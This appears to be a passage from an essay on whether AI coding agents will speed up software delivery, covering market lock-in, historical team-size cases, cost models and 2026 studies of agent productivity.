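Planning will probably speed up more slowly than coding or testing. Much of it is open-ended work, which agents still do poorly. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading agents. Planning also involves people who disagree. An agent can draft a compromise between surgeons and auditors about a hospital's records, but the hospital still has to get both groups to accept it. If planning stays at its old pace, a project with Brooks's proportions can be at most three times as fast, even if coding and testing take no time.

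## The case that markets and lock-in keep poor software in use

Cheap coding makes better software possible, but people benefit only if somebody builds it and they start using it. That may not happen when buyers can't tell good software from bad, when the people who choose it don't have to use it, when switching costs too much, or when an early product has already spread. Luu reports in *Why is it so hard to buy things that work well?* that engineers and investors often assume it will happen, reasoning that if a product could be much better, a competitor would already have made the better version and won.

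### Buyers who cannot judge quality

Owners of used cars know which ones are bad, or "lemons", and buyers don't. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed that this difference alone can destroy a market. Suppose the values of used cars to their owners are spread evenly from nothing to $2,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car could be sold at a gain to both sides. But if buyers can't tell the cars apart, they all sell at one price. At $1,000, owners offer only the cars worth less than that to them. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody pays $1,000. At $750, the owners of the better ones withdraw too, and the rest are worth about $560 on average to buyers. Whatever the price, the cars offered are worth less than that to buyers on average, so none sell.

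Software makers choose how good to make their products, so buyers' inability to judge quality affects what they build. Suppose a reliable backup program costs $120 per customer to make and is worth $150 to the customer, while an unreliable one costs $40 and is worth $60. If half the programs on sale are reliable and buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most $105, the average value. The maker of the reliable program then loses at least $15 on every sale, and has to lower its quality or stop selling it. *Lemon products disrupt the market* (apenwarr, 2007) summarises an article in which the security specialist Bruce Schneier applied this argument to security products.

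Luu's main example is a product that copies data from Postgres, a database, to Snowflake, a service for analysing data. Luu's employer, Wave, bought it from a leading company in the field, whose website repeatedly described it as reliable. The product lost, duplicated and corrupted data. It relied on rereading Postgres's log of changes, but Postgres discards the log once another program has read it. When the copying failed, Wave sometimes had to copy everything again at no more than 5 megabytes a second, or more than two days per terabyte.

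Luu thinks vendors have little reason to improve their software, because claiming that a product works brings in about as much money as making it work, and costs less. The company behind MongoDB, another database, made false claims about correctness and still beat competitors that had worked seriously on correctness. Database companies began to take correctness seriously only after one engineer, Kyle Kingsbury, had spent years publishing tests of their products, and most kinds of software have no one doing similar work.

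Luu's claim that nearly every market is a market for lemons goes well beyond these anecdotes. Buyers can try many programs before paying, and will notice a clumsy interface within a day. They are much worse at spotting weak security, rare defects and code that will be hard to change, so Akerlof's argument applies best to those flaws.

### Buyers who are not the users

*Arvind Narayanan on Enterprise Software (Twitter Thread)* (2019) compares business software to baby clothes. Outfits made for gift buyers look irresistible in the shop but have 18 buttons, while those made for parents fasten with magnets because parents have to put them on a screaming baby.

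Narayanan was writing about Blackboard, a program universities use to run courses, and complained that every task in it took at least fifteen clicks. Administrators buy Blackboard, but professors and students use it. The administrators can't easily test how convenient it is, so they compare lists of features. A vendor therefore gains by adding features, even when they make the program more confusing.

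Users' complaints can eventually have an effect. Narayanan's own university had just dropped Blackboard, whose market share had fallen dramatically. But Narayanan predicted that whichever vendor came to lead the market would probably end up with the same problem, because committees would go back to their lists once the complaints died down.

Hospital software may have the same problem. Melnick, Harry and colleagues (2020), in *Perceived Electronic Health Record Usability as a Predictor of Task Load*, analysed a survey from 2017 and 2018 in which 848 US physicians rated the usability of their health-record software. The average rating was 46.1 out of 100, which is an F grade and lower than Microsoft Excel's score. The analysis doesn't compare doctors who chose their own software with those whose employers chose it, so although it is evidence that the software fits doctors' needs poorly, it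 doesn't show why.

### Customers who cannot easily leave

Even buyers who use the software and can judge it may keep a product they know is worse than the alternatives. If they changed sellers, they would have to learn a new product or buy new equipment for it, which economists call a switching cost. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) reviews research on switching costs, including a study of how US federal agencies bought mainframe computers in the 1970s. The study found that agencies tended to buy again from the same vendor, even after accounting for other reasons that vendor might have suited them.

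A customer relationship management system (CRM) keeps a company's records of customers and sales. Penn (2026), in *Software Is No Longer a Moat*, considers it trivial to make a new CRM with AI, but "exceedingly painful" to get it through compliance checks, move the old data and retrain the staff.

Suppose a rival CRM would be worth $10,000 a year more to a company than its current one, net of price, but switching would cost $60,000. If the company plans five years ahead, switching would lose it $10,000, so it keeps its current CRM. If AI cuts the switching cost to $30,000, the company would gain $20,000 over the same period by switching.

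But the old vendor can respond by lowering its price. In the simplest model that Farrell and Klemperer describe, a seller that already has the customer can charge almost as much as the rival's price plus the switching cost. Once moving costs only $30,000, a discount of a little over $4,000 a year would be enough to keep this company. Cheaper switching would then save the company money but leave it with the worse software. The vendor can probably afford the discount, because supplying one more copy of a program costs very little.

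Leaving is even harder when a product has network effects, meaning that it becomes more useful to each customer as others adopt it. Immerman and Rodriguez (2026), in *Good news*, give the example of Salesforce, a widely used CRM. Because so many companies use it, other firms write add-ons for it and many administrators know how to run it. Suppose a better CRM would be worth $10,000 a year more than Salesforce to each company if they all moved, but $20,000 a year less to a company that moved alone, because it would lose the add-ons. No company would then want to move first, even though they would all gain by moving together.

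According to Farrell and Klemperer, if buyers know that one company could make the best product and win back the market whenever it wanted, they may all buy from it even if it never makes that product.

### Products that arrive first

In *The Rise of Worse is Better*, Gabriel asks why the Unix operating system and the C programming language spread much further than systems that he and other designers of the Lisp language considered better. The Lisp designers wanted to get everything right, even if that made a system large and slow to build, while the designers of Unix and C cared most about keeping the system itself simple.

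One difference was over how an operating system should handle an interruption to a long job that a program has requested. The Lisp designers thought the system should back out cleanly and restart the job itself. Unix sometimes just returned an error code, and every programmer had to write code to check for it and try again. This kept Unix simple, but if a programmer forgot the check, the program would have a defect.

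Unix and C ran well on small, slow computers, and programmers could easily adapt them to new ones. Gabriel estimates that they offered 50% to 80% of what people wanted. Once they had spread, their users had learned to expect less, and many more programmers had a reason to improve them. By 1987 Lisp compilers were about as good as C compilers, but far more experts wanted to work on the C ones.

This argument explains the success of incomplete software better than the success of bad software. Gabriel says the first version has to be "basically good", and he expected it to improve until it was almost right. He also had doubts about the whole idea and attacked it under a pseudonym in the winter of 1991–92, but he was defending it again by the time of *Back to the Future* (2000).

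### Where the savings from faster hardware went

Faster computers gave software makers an earlier windfall. In *A Plea for Lean Software* (1995), the computer scientist Niklaus Wirth complained that software was getting slower more rapidly than hardware was getting faster. People now call this Wirth's law, though he credited it to Martin Reiser. If a computer becomes ten times as fast but a new version of a program gives it twelve times as much to do, the user waits 20% longer. Wirth thought customers accepted bulky software because fast hardware hid some of its inefficiency and because they couldn't tell essential features from those that were nice to have. He had helped develop a compact system called Oberon to show that software could be smaller.

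*A 2024 Plea for Lean Software (with running code)* (2024) made the same complaint after his death. It describes 350-megabyte packages that draw graphs, and simple products that rely on 1,600 pieces of other people's code.

Parnas (1996), in *Why software jewels are rare*, replied to Wirth that customers prefer useful software to elegant software. Wirth had dismissed icons and overlapping windows as frills, but Parnas found overlapping windows very useful. Parnas also thought compatibility explained some of the bulk, because customers locked in to old files and equipment want even new software to work with them. And most programs had grown through repeated changes that their designers never had the chance to undo. People working on the 25 million lines of software that controlled the US telephone system estimated that, if they could start over, they could replace it with a program a small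 fraction of the size.

Vendors could easily spend the savings from cheap coding on features too. A vendor that wins customers by having the longest feature list can now lengthen it for much less money. In *Superhuman AI coding still makes software worse*, Angel gives a hypothetical example in which agents halve the share of changes that introduce a defect, from 10% to 5%, but make ten times as many changes, and so introduce five times as many defects. If all those changes go into one program, its users may encounter more defects, though Angel acknowledges that agents can also fix them.

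Faster hardware made bulky programs bearable but could not make them smaller. With AI agents, a company can remove unused features, replace a borrowed package with a few lines of code, or start over as the telephone engineers wished they could. It has a good reason to do this if customers notice slow or unreliable software and can leave. Otherwise, it will probably use most of the savings to add features, as companies did before.

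### How much cheap coding could change

Optimists reply that AI makes it easier both to build software and to challenge an established product. A small team can now afford to develop a rival for a few customers. Penn points out that a company with no old data isn't locked in, so better software may reach new organisations first. Farrell and Klemperer likewise find that switching costs mainly hinder sellers who need to win customers from rivals, and can even help sellers who serve only new customers.

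AI also makes it cheaper to convert old data. The investment firm Activant Capital claims that switching costs caused by the difficulty of moving data have fallen about tenfold, but in its example an insurer moved an old database only 50% faster than it could have without AI. Converting data is also only part of the work of switching. The table shows an invented three-part breakdown of the $60,000 cost of changing CRMs, in thousands of dollars.

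| | Before AI | Converting data costs half | Converting data is free | Everything costs half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converting data | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Retraining staff | 25 | 25 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Compliance checks | 15 | 15 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Total cost of moving | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Benefit over five years | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Net gain from moving | −10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Halving the cost of conversion would only make the company indifferent between switching and keeping its old program, and even free conversion would leave the total above 30. To bring it down to 30, AI would also have to make retraining and compliance cheaper, perhaps by copying the old program's screens so closely that staff have little to learn.

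A compatible replacement could also weaken network effects. If a new CRM works with Salesforce's add-ons, a company can switch without waiting for others to switch. Farrell and Klemperer find that compatibility often removes the advantage of having many existing customers. Large vendors therefore have a reason to keep their products incompatible, and intellectual property law can help them. Agents would also have to reproduce the old system safely, which is harder than writing a new one that looks similar.

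Immerman and Rodriguez, who invest in software companies, wrote in March 2026 that funds holding software shares had fallen 30% since the start of the year. They expect AI to put pressure on vendors that have "hostages, not customers". The fall in share prices is evidence that investors fear customers will leave, but it doesn't show that customers are leaving. According to IDC's *Agent Supplier or Featureware* (2026), large companies expect their existing software vendors to supply their AI agents, which suggests that many plan to stay with those vendors.

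Companies could also come to depend on AI tools. *Good vibes, bad vendors* argues that companies can still switch coding tools freely, because source code is plain text that any tool can read. But a company that no longer has programmers who understand its code would find it hard to manage without an AI vendor.

Faster coding has a mixed effect on the advantage of being early. If a rough version takes one year and a thorough one takes three, the rough one has two years to win users. If all the work went ten times as fast, that lead would shrink to about ten weeks. But the thorough version takes longer partly because it is harder to design, and agents speed up design less than coding, so the rough version would keep more of its lead.

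Cheaper code does little to help buyers judge quality. Suppose agents halve the cost of both backup programs, to $60 for the reliable one and $20 for the unreliable one. At the average price of $105, the reliable program now makes a $45 profit, so its maker can stay in business, but the unreliable one makes $85. Immerman and Rodriguez expect well-known brands to matter more if many unknown sellers appear. That would favour established vendors even when a newcomer's software is better.

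Of the mechanisms that keep poor software in use, the split between buyers and users is the one that cheaper coding affects least, because it doesn't change who chooses the software or what they know about using it. The exception is software that people make for themselves. Nurses could have an agent build a rota tool for their own ward, but they would still have to use the records system that the hospital's managers chose.

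## Small and large teams before AI

Long before coding agents existed, a few small teams built software that hundreds of millions of people used, while some very large teams struggled to deliver anything that worked. Six well-known systems show that team size depended on the amount of code, but also on what the software had to do, how its makers divided the work and what they could reuse. Slow coding was therefore only one reason that some systems needed many people.

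| System | People | Time | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS/360 | More than 1,000 at the peak | 1963–66 | About a million lines, by common estimates |
| Early Unix | A handful | 1969–74 | About 9,000 lines in its core in 1975 |
| HealthCare.gov | Staff of 33 companies, plus officials | 2011–13, to launch | Six main contracts worth $824 million by early 2014 |
| SQLite | Three maintainers | Since 2000 | 155,800 lines in 2023 |
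| WhatsApp | 32 engineers among about 55 staff | 2009–14, to its sale | 450 million monthly users |
| Linux kernel | About 1,700 contributors to each version in 2017 | Since 1991 | Nearly 25 million lines in 2017 |

### OS/360 and Unix

IBM's OS/360 had to run on a family of computers and handle almost any job a customer might have. It came out late, cost several times the estimate and performed poorly until IBM had issued several releases.

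One decision on the project comes close to an experiment on team size. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks recalls choosing who would write the specifications. The head of architecture had ten good people and wanted ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. Another manager had 150 people, who would otherwise have had nothing to do, and promised to finish on time. Brooks gave the job to the larger team, which also took the extra three months. He called the decision a multimillion-dollar mistake and estimated that the team's inconsistent design added a year to debugging.

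Productivity also varied a lot within the project. Groups writing control programs, which manage the machine, produced 600–800 debugged instructions per person-year, while groups writing language translators produced 2,000–3,000. *The Mythical Man-Month* notes a similar gap in figures from another large system, and Brooks could not tell whether its control programs took longer because they were more complex or because more people worked on them. Most comparisons of small and large teams have the same problem, since managers give hard jobs to big teams.

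Unix came out of the failure of Multics, another huge operating system. Bell Laboratories withdrew from that project in 1969 because it had not delivered anything usable, according to Dennis Ritchie's history, *The Evolution of the Unix Time-sharing System*. Ritchie, Ken Thompson and a few colleagues then made a much smaller system, which Thompson began on a little-used computer. By 1974 Unix ran on hardware costing as little as $40,000, and its main software had taken less than two person-years. Even a generous count of all the work up to then, about 30 person-years, is less than a hundredth of the work IBM put into OS/360.

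However, the two teams had very different jobs. Unix at first served its own authors and their colleagues, who could do without a missing feature or fix a fault themselves. IBM had promised its system to paying customers with many different machines. Thompson and Ritchie had also learned from Multics which ideas were worth keeping. Their success shows that a few people could make an excellent operating system if they were free to keep it small.

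### HealthCare.gov

Official reviews of HealthCare.gov give a more complicated account than the popular story, in which a few engineers rescued a website that many contractors had botched. Under the Affordable Care Act, the site lets people in most US states compare and buy health insurance. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which ran the project, awarded 60 contracts to 33 companies. It had no plan for a lead company to coordinate the others before the launch, according to HHS OIG's *Federal Marketplace*, a review by the US health department's inspector general.

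On the first day, 1 October 2013, about 250,000 people used HealthCare.gov at once, five times as many as CMS expected. Six of them chose a plan. HHS OIG (2017) attributed the failure mainly to a lack of clear leadership. For instance, the company that built the login system gave it too little capacity because it did not know that every visitor would have to use it. Each contractor could monitor only its own part of the site, although the parts had to work together.

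CMS also kept changing the requirements. The cost of the main marketplace system rose from $56 million in September 2011 to more than $209 million in February 2014. GAO's *Healthcare.gov* (2014), a report by Congress's auditors, attributes the increase mainly to these changes, made worse by weak oversight. CMS had ordered the work before it knew how many states or people the site would serve. Coding agents would have made each change cheaper, but CMS couldn't have used them to find out which states would join.

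The repair began on 18 October with a group of seven. Smith (2023), one of the seven, recalls discovering that the people running the site had no shared view of basic measurements such as how busy the servers were. Late that night the group persuaded CMS and its main contractor to install a monitoring program on some of the servers, and within moments everyone could see the delays and errors. The site worked 42% of the time in early November and more than 90% of the time by the end of the month.

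Brill (2014), in the TIME article *Obama's Trauma Team*, credits the newcomers with rescuing the site in about a tenth of the time that contractors had spent building it. But he also describes them leading dozens of engineers who worked for the original contractors. They kept the existing code because starting again would have taken too long. CMS appointed one company to coordinate the others and had staff from different employers work side by side. One official told HHS OIG that CMS had needed "an organizational surge" more than a technological one.

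CMS added people to a late project and the project recovered. The newcomers mainly helped by finding out what was wrong and getting people to fix the worst problems first, rather than by taking a share of the coding, so the recovery is less of an exception to Brooks's law than it first appears.

Better evidence for small teams came afterwards. A group called Marketplace Lite rewrote several parts of the site. The Atlantic article *The Secret Startup That Saved the Worst Website in America* (2015) reports that its programs cost one-fiftieth as much as the contractors' programs they replaced. The new programs also worked better. According to U.S. Digital Service's *Stabilizing and Improving HealthCare.gov*, a small team's new login system was available 99.99% of the time, and a new application form raised the share of people who completed it from about 55% to 85%.

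These teams did roughly the same jobs as the contractors, so the comparison is fairer than the one between Unix and OS/360. But the teams started with a much clearer idea of what the site had to do. The new login system served only HealthCare.gov, while the old one had to serve several government programmes. A large contractor also kept the rest of the site running, and GAO found that the cost of its contract had reached $175 million by June 2014.

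### SQLite and WhatsApp

SQLite is a small database that programmers build into other programs, including web browsers and phone apps. Its makers describe it as the most widely deployed database in the world. It has three maintainers, who accept no code from outsiders, according to the blog post *Collection of insane and fun facts about SQLite*.

Three people can manage SQLite partly because it grows slowly. It had 122,900 lines of code in January 2017 and 155,800 in May 2023, an increase of about 5,200 lines a year. They also test it very thoroughly. According to SQLite's page on testing, there is 590 times as much test code as program code, or about 92 million lines. Three people could not have typed that much, so programs must have generated most of it. Paul Dix argues that a few people can control a complicated program if they have a good way to verify it. That was therefore true of at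 least one program before AI agents.

But SQLite does one job. It reads and writes ordinary files on one machine, while the programs that contain it handle user accounts, screens and most networking. Its makers also adopted an existing query language, SQL, which already defined much of what the database had to do.

WhatsApp, the messaging service, had 32 engineers when Facebook agreed to buy it for $19 billion in February 2014. It had 450 million monthly users, or about 14 million per engineer. The number of users is a poor measure of how hard the software was to write, because a messaging service needs more servers when its users double but may need hardly any new functions. WhatsApp's founders also kept out advertising and games, and didn't add voice calls until 2015.

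They also relied on other people's work. WhatsApp's servers ran on FreeBSD, a free descendant of Unix, and its engineers programmed them in Erlang, a language that the telecoms company Ericsson had developed for telephone exchanges. Users' phones already held their address books, and Apple and Google distributed the app through their stores. WhatsApp did not have to employ the thousands of people who built these things.

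A small team could still neglect quality. WhatsApp worked well, but until 2012 it sent messages without encryption, so someone on the same Wi-Fi network could read them.

### How Linux absorbs so many people

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs on most web servers and, in modified form, on Android phones. Linus Torvalds started it alone in 1991. In 2017 about 1,700 people contributed to each new version, which came out every nine or ten weeks. If they had all needed to talk to each other, the 1.4 million possible pairs should have made the project unmanageable.

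Few of them do. More than half of the code is drivers, each of which operates a particular kind of device, and someone writing a driver for a network card can ignore a camera driver. Each area has its own maintainers, who review changes, reject many and pass the rest upwards, so Torvalds deals mostly with maintainers he knows.

The strictest boundary is between the kernel and the programs that run on it. A new version must not break programs that ran on the old one, so people who write those programs don't have to follow the kernel's development. Inside the kernel, developers may change how the parts connect, but whoever does so is expected to fix all the code that depends on that connection. This is one reason developers always need some coordination.

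MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2006), in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, found that the parts of Linux were more separable than those of the first version of the Mozilla web browser, which engineers at a single company had written. A redesign then made Mozilla more separable than Linux. The first finding fits Conway's idea that designs copy the organisations that make them, but the redesign shows that a team can also change a design on purpose.

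Many of the 1,700 contributors sent only one or two changes, and hardware companies paid others to make the companies' devices work. A much smaller group could probably have maintained a kernel for a few kinds of computer, but to support thousands of devices, the project needed people who knew those devices and had them to test.

### What cost models predict

The software engineer Barry Boehm turned the experience of many projects into a formula in 1981. His Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO, estimates the effort of a project in person-months:

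effort = *a* × size^*b*

Size is in thousands of lines of code, and *a* and *b* depend on the kind of project. In the basic version, *a* is 3.6 and *b* is 1.20 for the hardest class, software that has to work within tight constraints. A system of 500,000 lines in this class takes 3.6 × 500^1.20, or about 6,200 person-months (520 person-years). A companion formula gives a schedule of about 41 months, which implies an average staff of about 150.

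Because *b* is above 1, effort grows faster than size. Twice as much code takes 2.3 times the effort. If the same 500,000 lines made up ten separate programs of 50,000 lines each, the total would be about 3,900 person-months, or 37% less. In this model, dividing the system this way could save at most that much, since its parts would still have to work together. Boehm and Valerdi (2008) explain in *Achievements and Challenges in Cocomo-Based Software Resource Estimation* that the exponent stands for influences that matter more in larger projects, such as rework after a poor design and how well the people involved get on.

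Boehm fitted the 1981 model to 63 projects, many of them from the aerospace company TRW. He and his colleagues fitted a later version, COCOMO II, to 161 projects. Its estimates were within 30% of the actual effort for three quarters of those projects. That is a respectable result, but it overstates the model's accuracy because they had used the same projects to set its coefficients. Both models describe how much effort organisations typically used, which can be far more than a superb team would need.

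Skill accounts for part of the difference. Fuller versions of COCOMO multiply the estimate by factors such as ability and required reliability, and in 1981 the top ratings for analysts and programmers together halved it. Individuals can differ by more than that. *The Mythical Man-Month* cites a study by Sackman, Erikson and Grant in which the best of a group of experienced programmers were about ten times as productive as the worst. But even half the estimate for 500,000 lines is more than 200 person-years.

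The larger part comes from writing less code. COCOMO takes the number of lines as an input, so it doesn't account for a team's skill in finding a design that needs a tenth as many, which would cut the estimated effort by 94%. For the 9,000 lines in the core of Unix, even COCOMO's hardest class of project gives an estimate of only about four person-years. Thompson and Ritchie needed roughly half that, which is impressive but a small difference compared with IBM's effort, which was more than a thousand times theirs.

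SQLite suggests another explanation for what looks like a tiny team's extraordinary output. Much of it comes from a team of ordinary or somewhat better productivity working for more than twenty years. COCOMO gives about 40 person-years for a program of SQLite's size in the easiest class and 130 in the hardest. Three people working full time from 2000 to 2023 would have put in 69. This comparison understates their productivity, because the 69 person-years include maintenance, which COCOMO leaves out.

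### What studies of many projects find

Most studies that compare large numbers of projects find that each person produces less as teams grow. *From Aristotle to Ringelmann* (Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer, 2016) analysed 58 open-source projects with more than 30,000 developers and found that output per person fell with team size. It linked the fall to the growing number of people who had to edit each other's code.

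*How Much Is the Whole Really More than the Sum of Its Parts?* (Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi, 2014) had found the opposite in other open-source projects, reporting bursts in which doubling the number of active contributors more than doubled the activity. The two results may be less contradictory than they look. An exciting period attracts contributors and makes each of them busier, so activity per person can rise with the number of people even if the extra people don't help the others.

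In *Software: Hard Data* (2006), the consultant Phillip Armour described an analysis of several hundred business projects by QSM, a company that sells estimating tools. Teams of about 29 people finished only 12 days sooner on average than teams of about three that produced a similar amount of software, and they created around six times as many defects.

These figures do not show that cutting a team from 29 people to three would add only 12 days to a project. Managers may have chosen large teams for projects that were already difficult or late, and two programs of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. Selection can also have the opposite effect. Boehm and Valerdi report that some organisations were more productive on their most complex software because they gave it to their best people. Nobody has removed these biases by assigning hundreds of real projects to large and small teams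 at random.

Evidence links defects to scattered responsibility as well as headcount. *Don't Touch My Code!* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2011) studied Windows Vista and Windows 7. It found that components with many minor contributors tended to fail more often than those with one clear main author, even after accounting for the size and complexity of the code. So a large organisation might avoid some defects without cutting its staff by giving every component an owner, as Linux does.

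### What small teams could already do

The well-known small teams are a biased sample. Suppose 10,000 teams of five try to build a major product and one in a thousand succeeds. Ten become famous, and anyone who studies only those ten will think that five people are enough. Software projects did often fail. In a 2006 survey that Boehm and Valerdi cite, organisations cancelled 19% of their software projects before completion, and another 46% ran over budget and schedule. The survey covered teams of all sizes, so it doesn't show whether small teams failed more often.

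This bias has less effect on comparisons in which both groups had a similar job. Brooks's ten architects never wrote the specifications, so he was partly guessing that they would have done better, but the small teams at HealthCare.gov replaced working parts of a large system at a fraction of the cost. Together with the QSM figures, these comparisons make it likely that many organisations used far more people than the job required. Some of the savings that companies now attribute to AI may always have been available to managers willing to use a smaller team.

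Without AI, a few excellent programmers could build and maintain software that much of the world depends on. One programmer wrote the first version of Bun in a year. Such programmers succeeded when the software had a narrow purpose, they could decide what it should do, and they could build on existing operating systems, languages and networks. Many also had time, or at least no deadline for getting everything working.

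In none of these cases did a handful of people meet the demands of dozens of agencies and companies by a legal deadline, or support thousands of devices. Brooks thought a small team would be too slow for the largest systems, and nothing in the record before AI refutes him. Small teams could already build popular apps, though perhaps more slowly than five people with agents can. Those five people would be doing something new if they built a working replacement for OS/360 or the whole of HealthCare.gov in a year or two.

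## Whether faster coding becomes more finished software

Developers who use coding agents produce much more code, but the largest studies find a far smaller rise in finished software. A change can wait for a reviewer, fail its tests, or sit in a project that never issues a release. Three studies published in 2026 measured both how much code developers wrote and what happened to it. Their data end in March or April 2026, so they mostly describe the agents of 2025.

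### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using public records of their work and Microsoft's private records of who used GitHub Copilot. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. They chose the earlier year because someone who seemed to work without AI in 2025 might have been using it privately. The table shows the average change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

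| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Agents the developer supervises | Agents working alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3× |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9× |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5× |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | 1.3× |

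The last column is the sum of the three effects, although no group of developers went through all three stages during the study. The autocomplete figures come from people who adopted it in 2022, and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025. Agents working alone add nothing to the figure for releases because the agents in the study could not issue releases.

The true gap between code written and software finished is probably smaller than the gap between 17.3 and 1.3. Agents often use more lines than a person would for the same job, which inflates the first figure. Releases also vary in size. If a team releases a new version monthly and doubles the improvements in each, its release count stays the same.

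The averages also give every developer equal weight. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. In the study, the least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits with agents they supervised, and the most active quarter made 62% more. The 62% figure is probably a better guide to professionals working full time on large systems.

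The estimate for releases is the least certain. Most developers had released nothing in the weeks before they adopted a tool, so Demirer and colleagues had no baseline for them and excluded them. Among the rest, releases rose 29% for users of Claude Code but hardly at all for users of GitHub's supervised agent or OpenAI's Codex. The tools may differ, or Claude Code may have attracted more skilled developers.

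Developers might also adopt a new tool just before a busy period, which would make any tool look effective. Demirer and colleagues tested this by applying their method to Docker, a tool that packages programs and doesn't use AI. Docker adopters made 23% more commits in the long run, compared with 109% more for adopters of supervised agents. Busy periods can therefore explain only a small part of the agent adopters' increase.

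### Whether anyone uses the extra programs

More programs are reaching the app stores. Demirer and colleagues counted between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000 in 2026. The number of new Android apps on Google's store partly recovered after a long decline that ended in early 2025.

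But total use of new programs did not rise. Demirer and colleagues added up the downloads that each month's new programs received in their first three months. For iPhone apps, they used ratings because they could not see downloads. The totals stayed roughly flat on the two phone stores and kept falling for Chrome. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

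Some of the extra apps still found users. If launches doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 a month while the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%, the number of apps with at least ten ratings would rise by a third, from 8,400 to 11,200. However, only 2,800 of the extra 40,000 apps would have received even ten ratings.

Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether the new apps have hardly any users because they are worse than earlier ones or because people have no time for more apps. They also did not measure improvements to existing apps or software that companies write for their own use. Their results are therefore good evidence that faster coding has produced many small, little-used programs, but weak evidence about large systems.

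### Why plentiful code can add so little

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to a weak link, the slowest stage of the work. If people have to review, test and assemble everything AI writes, more code helps only as far as they can keep up.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and pairs of wheels. Above 1, more of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the work needed at the next. At that value, if the price of AI output halved relative to that of human work, a company minimizing its costs would use only 19% more AI output per hour of human work.

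Suppose the online shop makes finished software (*Y*) from AI output (*A*) and human work such as reviewing and testing (*H*), and gives the two equal weight:

*Y* = (½*A*^−3 + ½*H*^−3)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity: (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Each quantity starts at 1.

| AI output (*A*) | Human work (*H*) | Finished software (*Y*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
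| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.51 |

Doubling AI output gives the shop 21% more finished software, and no increase in AI output can raise the amount finished by more than 26%. If the shop already has ten times the AI output, the amount it finishes depends almost entirely on the human work, so doubling that work doubles the finished software. The shop could do that by hiring more reviewers or by giving its existing ones tools that make them twice as fast.

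Demirer and colleagues also give 26% as the limit for equal weights, but those weights are only an illustration. For the real chain, which has five steps between lines of code and releases, they estimated a weight of 0.75 on the output of the previous stage. With that weight, unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%. Autocomplete, which more than tripled the amount of code, already gets nearly all of that gain. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, which in this model is possible only if they also helped with later stages, such as preparing pull requests.

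The model is a rough guide at best. Demirer and colleagues chose its two values to fit five results for autocomplete and assumed that every stage works the same way. They call the evidence suggestive. Their calculation also holds human work constant, but developers who spend less time coding can spend more time reviewing and testing. Amdahl's formula accounts for this shift, so it gives larger gains when coding makes up much of the work.

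### Completed work in 718 companies

A company cares more about whether a new function works for its customers than about how many releases it issues. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, looked for that kind of result at 718 firms, using records of about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026. The records came from Jellyfish, which sells tools for tracking engineering teams. Because some firms took longer than others to test and approve AI tools, Chen and Stratton could compare firms that had adopted them with firms that had not yet.

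After firms adopted agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code, made 20% more commits and opened 23% more pull requests. These gains are smaller than those on GitHub partly because they are averages over everyone at a firm, including people who did not use the agents.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting completed projects and completed tasks, meaning tasks whose code had gone into use. Both rose slightly, but the increases were too small to distinguish from chance. For agents, the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. Firms might have completed the same number of tasks but chosen bigger ones, so they also used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer. They found no sign that the tasks had grown.

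Part of the problem was code review. With agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Even without these delays and revisions, 30% more code would not have meant 30% more software. If coding is 30% of the work and becomes 1.3 times as fast, Amdahl's formula gives 7% more output. That is within the 12% limit, so the study doesn't show how much of the shortfall came from slow reviews.

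Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment either. Their estimates for agents rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total staff and of more than 13.8% in its engineering staff, so firms could have lost 13 of every 100 engineers on average without the study detecting it. The result is evidence against large job cuts caused by agents before spring 2026, but it doesn't show how many people each system needed, because a firm that needs fewer engineers for one system may move them to another.

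The 12% limit is a better guide to how many people would be needed. If output per person rose by 12%, 89 people could do the work of 100. If it rose by 30%, as releases on GitHub did, 77 could. Either saving would matter to a company, but neither comes close to letting five people do the work of fifty.

### A company that ordered twice the output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a customer-support software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of Claude Code and a similar tool, Cursor. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

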